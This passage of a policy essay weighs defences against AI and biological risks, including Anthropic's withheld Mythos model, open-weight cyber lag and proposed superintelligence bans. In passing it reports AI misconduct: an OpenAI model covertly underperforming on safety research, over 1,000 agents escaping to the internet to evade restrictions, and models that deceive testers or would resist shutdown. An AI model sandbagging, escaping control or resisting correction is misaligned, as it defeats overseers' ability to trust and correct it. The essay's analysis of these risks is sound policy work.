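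The policy does not make mirror life illegal. A laboratory without federal funding can ignore the policy, although this may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. According to another footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would take a new law. By September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention does not prohibit such research either if its purpose is peaceful.

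### Objections

Some scientists think mirror bacteria would starve outside a laboratory, since most of the sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for them. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study that used this argument to suggest that survival in the wild is harder than the warnings assume. Adamala and colleagues had already replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that common environments contain enough of them for bacteria to grow. A shortage of food might still slow the bacteria a great deal, but researchers can't safely measure the effect by releasing them.

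Others worry about the effect on useful research. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a Geneva debate, points out that public concern has centred on an organism that may never exist, while mirror molecules already have promising uses in medicine and pollution cleanup. Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, a Swiss foundation that studies emerging science, argued for a few clear, narrow prohibitions rather than a sweeping global framework.

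Even people who want a narrow ban disagree about what it should cover. Some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, according to WHO. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version could be a large step towards mirror life, but it could also make mirror drugs more cheaply. Banning only the finished organism would allow this research, but would leave less time to act if someone decided to go on and build the organism.

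The American policy shows the risk of too broad a rule. It covers research on all germs, and microbiologists objected to it for reasons that had little to do with mirror life. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. About half of the 40 projects the government had suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, Huxiu reports. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the wording was so unclear that the policy could be too strict or too lax.

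Some people are also suspicious of who is raising the alarm. Much of the recent work on the risks has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction, according to GESDA. Two of the four chairs of Carnegie's group signed the original warning, and its secretariat has support from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which campaigns on the issue. These ties are a reason to seek out sceptical reviewers, but they do not make the biology wrong, and several signers were arguing against their own former research plans.

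### How long the halt could last

Most of the conditions that helped the 1974 pause on gene splicing now hold for mirror life. Few laboratories could attempt to create mirror life, public funders pay for most of the relevant science, and the leading researchers support the halt. Nobody has built a career or an industry on mirror bacteria, so stopping means giving up less than it did with gene splicing.

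The two halts differ mainly in length. In 1974 scientists had to hold back for seven months, during which the technique hardly changed. A halt on mirror life might have to last for generations, while permitted research on mirror molecules and artificial cells keeps making the halt easier to break. A group outside the universities might eventually be able to try creating mirror life, and it would not need a grant or a publication.

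At the Geneva debate someone asked how the rest of the world could hold the few capable countries to their promises. Escher and another speaker, Adam Day, cited the Montreal Protocol as a case where shared benefits had led countries to comply. Countries would also have a shared motive to comply with a ban on mirror life, because none would gain from an uncontrollable infection. But verification would have to catch violations sooner. The ozone layer could withstand the slow discovery of illegal CFCs, but if the first sign of a violation were a mirror bacterium in the soil, it would probably be too late to stop the spread.

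## Building protection against advanced AI

The scientists who warned about mirror life could think of no defence that would protect enough people, animals and plants. By contrast, those who want to build protection against AI can use AI itself, because a model that can break into software can also find the weak points early enough for someone to repair them. In 2026 defenders got a head start of several months with such a model. They repaired a good deal of software but found flaws in much more.

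### Crawford's solutionism

Crawford calls his approach to AI safety "solutionism". Writing on The Roots of Progress, he criticises both optimists who dismiss the risks and pessimists who respond by trying to slow or stop progress. He argues that solutionists should look for risks as eagerly as any pessimist, then work out how to make the technology safe enough for progress to continue.

Crawford thinks people who like technology are wrong to see safety as the enemy. He counts protection from plague, famine and fire among the main achievements of progress. Early cars had no turn signals, and some early X-ray technicians lost their hands because they worked without shielding. Companies now test self-driving cars far more carefully than anyone tested the first cars. He considers this rational, since people whose lives are already safe have less reason to accept a new danger. He therefore wants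 some protection in place before the first disaster, which puts him closer to Tegmark than his history of fire suggests.

His case also does not depend on an AI that turns against people. If AI controlled aircraft, power plants and financial markets, an ordinary bug could cause a disaster.

Crawford also argues that people are already worried about AI, and that if its supporters offer no solution that lets development continue, governments will adopt someone else's. He fears a repeat of nuclear power, where he thinks excessive caution stalled progress for decades. He prefers the American approach to self-driving cars, which companies have put on the roads cautiously and in stages.

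### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more specific programme called defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he applies the idea to defences against physical attacks, disease, hacking and misinformation. He also wants these defences to work without a powerful central authority, because the people in charge may themselves be the danger.

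Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus gets through, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it, and hospitals prepare to make a vaccine from public instructions. Filters already clean indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out within two months.

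To see how these layers combine, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Air filters halve this to 1.5, which is still enough for an epidemic. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent 70% of the infections they would have caused, the number drops to 0.87 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the same precautions would leave it at 1.74.

Buterin opposes a general slowdown of technology, partly because delay does great harm and partly because whoever cheats will get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, including efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but doubts it can work forever.

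The criticism Buterin found most convincing was that if superintelligence is only about six years away, people can't build all these defences in time, so they also have to slow down the dangerous work. He accepts this and suggests starting with legal liability. Users, developers and the companies that offer AI services could all have to pay for the harm the AI does. The owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe could also be liable, which would give a power company, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers.

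Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of building defences, but he would also want governments to be able to impose a moratorium if liability were not enough. They would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He thinks one year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. Industrial AI chips could be designed to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Approval would cover every chip or none, so no country could quietly exempt its own.

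The idea has attracted some investors. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed Buterin, reports that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by his first essay on the subject.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would also put most of the effort into defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments would prepare for harm by setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders to adopt AI.

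Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people have powerful AI. Governments might require licences, restrict chip exports or prohibit open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They expect such limits to fail because the know-how is already widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. They also call the limits brittle, because if everyone's safety depends on restricting access to a few models, a single theft can undo it.

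Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, support this approach with the history of computer security. Programmers have long had free tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

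They admit that the early internet did not go smoothly, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect AI to cause similar trouble, and worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which can do little to defend themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have not done more to build resilience because it needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, which the United States is bad at arranging. A restriction on a few AI companies, by contrast, may need only an order from the president. Cities had a similar problem getting many separate owners to pay for fireproof construction.

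Their argument is much stronger against human misuse of AI than against an AI that escapes control. They call the second danger speculative, meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero. They also concede that some resilience measures, including releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so changing course might come too late.

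### Standards, and checks on DNA orders

Ball expects AI to become safer much as aircraft did. In the debate that The Cognitive Revolution published, he said that regulators check many specific things, such as whether the turbine blades have the right chemistry, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. People learned what to check from long experience, but nobody yet has a comparable list for an AI system that can do almost anything.

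Until such standards exist, Ball would rather control physical steps than software, which is easy to copy. For example, someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus with AI's help might need to order DNA. The companies that make DNA can compare each order with the genes of known germs before filling it. Ball worked on policies for this kind of screening while in the Trump administration, and says AI makes them more urgent.

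Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening, along with closer tracking of dangerous materials. An attacker still has to get equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from a text, so there are several chances to stop him. These checks would work whether he got his instructions from an AI, a textbook or a colleague. Screening would miss an order placed with a company that doesn't screen, and software that looks for known genes might not recognise a newly designed one.

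Ball told Tegmark that good standards for AI would take a decade or perhaps more, and agreed that superintelligence might come first. Ball finds this tolerable because he thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. Someone who took the danger more seriously could accept everything he says about how standards develop and still conclude that superintelligence should wait for them.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos

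Computer security is the best test so far of whether defenders can use AI faster than attackers. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaws it found included:

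- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything wrong;
- several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

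The maintainers had fixed all of these before the announcement. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This was a voluntary, partial ban by one company, meant to give defenders time. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

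Six weeks later, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier model.

Repairs were slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of these projects.

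| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some flaws that only the model had rated as serious. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code did better, using a publicly available Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, but there turned out to be too few people to check and repair the code.

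The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project excellent public relations, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and pointed out that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Schneier's complaint about patches was fair but early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. He was also right that outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's figures, though Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of some unreleased findings so that people can later confirm what it knew at the time.

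By October Anthropic was offering newer models, including Mythos 5.1, to qualified security professionals with fewer of the usual blocks.

### Proving that software cannot crash

Finding flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. A file of just one kilobyte can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, so nobody can test a program on all of them. In formal verification, a programmer instead writes a mathematical proof that the program behaves correctly for every input of a certain kind, and a computer checks each step. Writing such proofs used to be far too slow for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of one operating system.

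In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. It had to fix some of the code before it could prove anything about it.

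EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries. They rule out crashes and memory errors for any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. This is a real gain because many of the worst attacks exploit memory errors. But the same library could still fail in a program that uses it differently. A program that never crashes may also let the wrong person log in, and no proof about code can stop an employee from giving away a password.

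People also have to install the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will make proofs cheaper, but says large projects and slow-moving organisations may remain obstacles for some time.

### How long defenders have

A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself can delay attackers only until someone else releases one that is just as good. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability may be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind in December.

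AISI's tests support the same conclusion. It had estimated the gap in hacking ability at 6–10 months for most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi, whose developer published its weights in November, with Mythos, which Anthropic had introduced in June. They did about equally well on three new simulated attacks. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't recall it.

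Defenders have to fit several jobs into those months. Suppose they need six weeks to get access to a new model and scan their software, two weeks to check the findings and two weeks to write a patch, and that most users take another 13 weeks to install it. The whole process takes 23 weeks. A lag of six and a half months, or 28 weeks, leaves five weeks to spare. With a lag of four months, attackers would have the model more than five weeks before most users had the patch. Some hospital equipment and old routers may never get the patch.

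A patch can also help attackers by revealing the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Firefox is open source, so its developers publish a security fix in the code before users receive the update that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to identify the flaws and build working attacks. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Better repair therefore has to include getting fixes to users faster.

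Six to seven months after the Mythos announcement would be October or early November 2026, and so many critical flaws did become public in October that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has argued in favour of open models, described it as the point when the cyber risks of AI started to become real. He also mentioned reports that emergency security teams were overstretched, but took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people were being drawn into repairs.

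On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold closed models, so some did not have to wait for open models to catch up with closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

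This evidence favours Kapoor and Narayanan on two points. Withholding a model gained only months, and ordinary defences still worked where people used them. It also supports temporary restriction more than they tend to allow, because Mozilla and others used those months to repair flaws that attackers could otherwise have looked for with the same model. Nobody can say how many attacks this prevented.

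### Testing institutes, safety cases and auditors

Protecting cities from fire took brigades and inspectors as well as pumps, and similar institutions are beginning to form for AI. Government testing institutes are the furthest along. AISI measures what models can do and publishes results that software companies can use as advance notice. Its American equivalent was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ball says the new name reflects its main purpose, which is to produce technical standards. Both institutes can detect a dangerous ability in a model, but that does not stop anyone from releasing the model.

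A safety case goes further by making the developer responsible for showing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a claim, such as "this model cannot copy itself out of our data centre", and backs it with arguments and evidence that others can challenge. Tegmark compares this to nuclear power, where a company may not start building a reactor until it has calculated that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a highly capable AI deceives its testers, so an AI safety case relies much more on judgement.

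*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These procedures are in use, but OpenAI runs them itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

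In early December the auditors had been promised but were not yet in place. They may also lack the backing that insurers and fire codes gave Underwriters Laboratories. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too strict, unless the rules prevent it. The accord is voluntary, so a company could also withdraw.

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos.

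### Whether defence can cover everything

People who favour a ban object that protection has to succeed in every field, because an attacker needs only one weak spot. Excellent computer security, for example, would not help against a mirror bacterium. If there are five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and defenders have an independent 90% chance of being ready for each, they have only a 59% chance of being ready for all five (0.9⁵).

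Defenders can reply that most attacks have several stages and that blocking any one stage stops the attack. If an attacker has to complete five stages and defenders block each one 40% of the time, he succeeds in fewer than 8% of attempts (0.6⁵). This is why Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize the practical difficulties of making a germ weapon so strongly.

Both calculations are sound, and which one applies depends on the danger. A person making a germ weapon faces a series of obstacles, but a superintelligence might look for a route with fewer obstacles, including one nobody had thought to guard, and it could try again after each failure. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people have advantages over an AI system too. They can examine its internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and refuse to trust it with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. These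 are good reasons to expect safety from systems that people can still understand and switch off, but they are weaker for a system that can detect when it is being tested.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Some protections also make AI more useful. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, a method that researchers concerned with safety helped to develop. This training made models more polite and obedient, and helped turn them into popular products that brought in money to build larger models. Similarly, mine owners used the safety lamp to open pits that had been too dangerous to work.

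Buterin proposes being selective about which protections to build. Air filters, DNA screening and software patches do little to make AI more powerful, so people can support them without worrying about advancing AI. Research that makes AI systems obey instructions is harder to classify. It reduces the danger from each system, but companies may then give those systems more freedom, as in other cases of risk compensation. Refusing to do the research would not obviously help, because companies under commercial pressure might deploy the systems anyway.

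AI could also speed up protective research, but it may help with some kinds of research more than others. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse on safety research than on matched work to make AI more capable.

### Whether small accidents are useful warnings

The other objection is that good protection could hide the danger until it is too late. Chicago broadly banned wooden buildings and Parliament regulated mine exits only after disasters. If safeguards prevent every small AI disaster, the public may never demand a ban, and the first serious failure could kill everyone.

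Under some assumptions, preventing small AI accidents increases the risk of a terminal disaster, because those accidents could have led to a ban. Suppose that an uncontrolled AI has a 10% chance of causing a terminal disaster, and that a ban would lower this to 2%. If small accidents happen, there is a 30% chance that they lead to a ban, which makes the overall risk 7.6%. If protection prevents the accidents, the chance of a ban falls to 10% and the overall risk rises to 9.2%. The protection would still be worth having if it also reduced the risk of the terminal disaster by more than about 17%. Better methods for controlling AI systems could do this, but a software patch that only keeps a website running might not.

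Even so, allowing preventable accidents in the hope of a political reaction would be cruel to the victims and a poor strategy. People often learn a narrower lesson than the one intended. Boston repealed its new building law within a year of its great fire, and Black October led to more people repairing software. A series of small accidents that everyone survives could even persuade the public that AI is a danger they can learn to live with.

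People can also act on a warning without waiting for an accident, as they did with gene splicing and CFCs. Tests of AI systems can provide such warnings if companies and institutes publish the bad results. Ball opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 because he was not yet convinced that models would become dangerous in that way. Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems step by step and did much better at biology and hacking. Ball changed his estimate of the risk, and in 2025 he supported a narrower version of the bill.

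## The proposal to ban superintelligence

Ball changed his estimate of AI risk after seeing what one new model could do. People who want to ban superintelligence think governments have already had enough warnings of this kind, and that the next one may come too late. Since October 2025 they have gone from a one-sentence public statement to a draft treaty and a bill in the US Congress. Both would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

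### The case for a ban

The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and firm public support. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed. Thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the institute's polling 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Those who agreed did not have to weigh what they would lose under a ban.

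The statement leaves open who would judge whether there was enough agreement to lift the ban. A fairly small group of sceptical scientists could keep the ban going indefinitely if "broad scientific consensus" is read strictly, while scientists employed by AI companies could end it if the phrase is read loosely.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a more pessimistic case than most of the signatories. Training an AI model adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs look right, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers or write new goals into them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would end up with goals its makers did not intend. It would then have reasons to stop people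 from switching it off or building a rival, or it might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Many researchers accept the description of training but not the conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI, cites existing models that lie to users, cheat on tasks and give forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. These failures show that control is imperfect, but they are weaker evidence that it would fail completely in a more capable system, or that the failure would be fatal.

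Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, is more concerned with security. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) points out that every existing defence system assumes that people control the most dangerous weapons, whereas a superintelligence would act for itself. He also argues that solving the technical problem would not be enough, because if there were no law, another company or country could go ahead without using the solution.

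In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a September essay for TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He thinks they have learned too little from Anthropic's Mythos model. He says the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of new models, and later with export controls that barred foreigners from a scaled-back version of Mythos. In his view, these measures treat AI as a weapon that the wrong people might get, and do nothing about companies trying to build something nobody could control.

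### Limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft treaty starts with the United States and China, which would run it together and bring in other countries later. It measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. MIRI's *Summary* gives these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report the run, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and a technical body monitors it |
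| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much training as the treaty would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Both models are from 2025, and neither was the best of that year. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. The treaty, drafted by four researchers, sets a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

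Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside a building, so they would track the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips to a monitored site. A well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could hide a cluster that small, but they would need a long time to do anything the treaty bans with it.

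New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Existing chips are harder to find. Intelligence agencies and police would search for them using sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The largest data centres are hard to hide. According to Miotti, the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a large one in the United Arab Emirates.

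At each monitored site, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would need regular physical access at first, though devices built into the chips might later do some of the checking. If inspectors could not verify what a site was doing, the site would have to close.

### Limits on research, and enforcement

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Some of the restricted research could instead help developers hide training from inspectors, such as methods for spreading one training run across many small sites. Researchers could still work on AI for medical diagnosis, self-driving cars or factories. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. Governments would interview these people and protect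 any who reported violations.

Members would first pressure countries outside the treaty by refusing to sell them chips or chip-making machines, and then by imposing sanctions. If that failed, a member could attack a facility developing superintelligence, either by hacking it or with military force. The attacker would have to give its reasons publicly, limit harm to bystanders and end the attack once the project stopped. The treaty's council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

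A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. During that year, the other members could take steps to make sure it no longer had the means to build superintelligence, and the departing country would have to cooperate. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would therefore have little reason to wait out the year.

The treaty could end once researchers had spent years solving AI control problems, agreed on methods that work and had strong safeguards against misuse. The drafters also suggest that any superintelligence should come from a single project under worldwide monitoring. All this might take decades. They admit that no government is ready to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps. The first could be a joint promise not to use AI to attack power grids and other vital systems, followed by advance notice of large training runs.

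### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as either a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or leave it powerless, and then do it.

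The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the limit in MIRI's treaty. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

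People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could dissolve them. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

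The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* justifies the bill by describing an incident at OpenAI that became public in July. More than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release also quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous, and says none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them.

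*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. But the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Trump told the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States would stay ahead.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, against superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses asked Andy Burnham to support it, and that his government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

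### Whether a law can separate superintelligence from useful AI

The American bill would ban more than superintelligence. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, modify its own functions, and automate or greatly speed up AI research.

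Existing models may already meet this description. In an article for the magazine Reason, Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw products that people now use. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer who went ahead despite knowing that a model might well have one of these abilities could face prosecution.

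Roll Call quotes Casar saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. A supporter could add that the list is broad on purpose. It may be too late to ban a system once it clearly exceeds people at most tasks, so a useful law has to stop developers earlier. That is a good reason to ban some precursors, but not to ban possession of any model that can deceive someone. Congress could fix this by setting a high threshold for each ability or by requiring several abilities together.

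The definition of superintelligence is also hard to apply. In the sponsors' summary of 3 September, a system counted as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later uses only "exceeds", according to press reports. Lawyers could still argue about which tasks to count and which humans to compare the system with. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) thinks that the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI and that authoritarians could exploit the vague rules.

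MIRI's treaty mostly avoids this problem because inspectors can count chips and operations. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a government has to choose between a rule that is easy to check and one that describes the danger.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the atomic bomb, made a more general objection in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for Fortune magazine. He thought useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that nobody could ever "separate the lions from the lambs". He also thought the branches of technology depended on one another, so stopping the dangerous ones would eventually mean stopping all technical progress. He pointed to governments' attempts to keep military science secret from other scientists, which in his experience worked for perhaps five years.

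His argument applies unusually well to AI. The abilities that let a model find a flaw in a hospital's software also let it fix the flaw, and better reasoning helps with almost everything. MIRI's drafters concede that their research limits would have to be fairly broad within AI, though they hope the limits would have little effect on other fields.

But von Neumann's conclusion is too sweeping. Governments banned white phosphorus matches and CFCs without banning other matches or refrigerants, and neither chemistry nor progress stopped. He was also writing about the long run. If scientists need 15 years to learn how to control a superintelligence, the ban has to last only that long, although that is three times as long as the secrets he had in mind. He expected people to get by through patience, flexibility and day-to-day judgement, and did not claim that building defences would solve the problem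 either.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Some of the people who most want to make AI safe oppose a halt because they need powerful models to study. Nobody can observe how a very capable system deceives its testers until one exists. Several companies also hope to have AI do most of the safety research, and a ban on training stronger models would deprive them of the systems they need for that.

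MIRI's drafters reply that a model good enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. A weak model will probably not help enough, and people would have to trust a strong model's work on safety before they know whether it is safe. The drafters grant that the plan might work if developers were much more careful than today's, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

Researchers also have more left to learn from existing models than the objection implies. They cannot yet confidently explain why a model made a particular choice, and Miotti quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people understand maybe 3% of what goes on inside one. The treaty would leave these models available and could permit special training runs for narrow safety purposes. After some years, though, researchers might exhaust what they can learn from a 2026 model about a much stronger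 one. In the 1970s, biologists could show that gene splicing was less dangerous than they had feared because they could run the risky experiment in a sealed laboratory, but nobody knows how to build the equivalent for a superintelligence.

### Who would hold the power

A ban strong enough to work would give governments a lot of control over computing. They would know where every large group of AI chips was and what it was doing, and would monitor thousands of researchers. The United States and China would each have a veto over changes to MIRI's treaty, while other countries would have to give up a technology without much say. If the ban ended with a single official project to build superintelligence, whoever ran it would have a monopoly.

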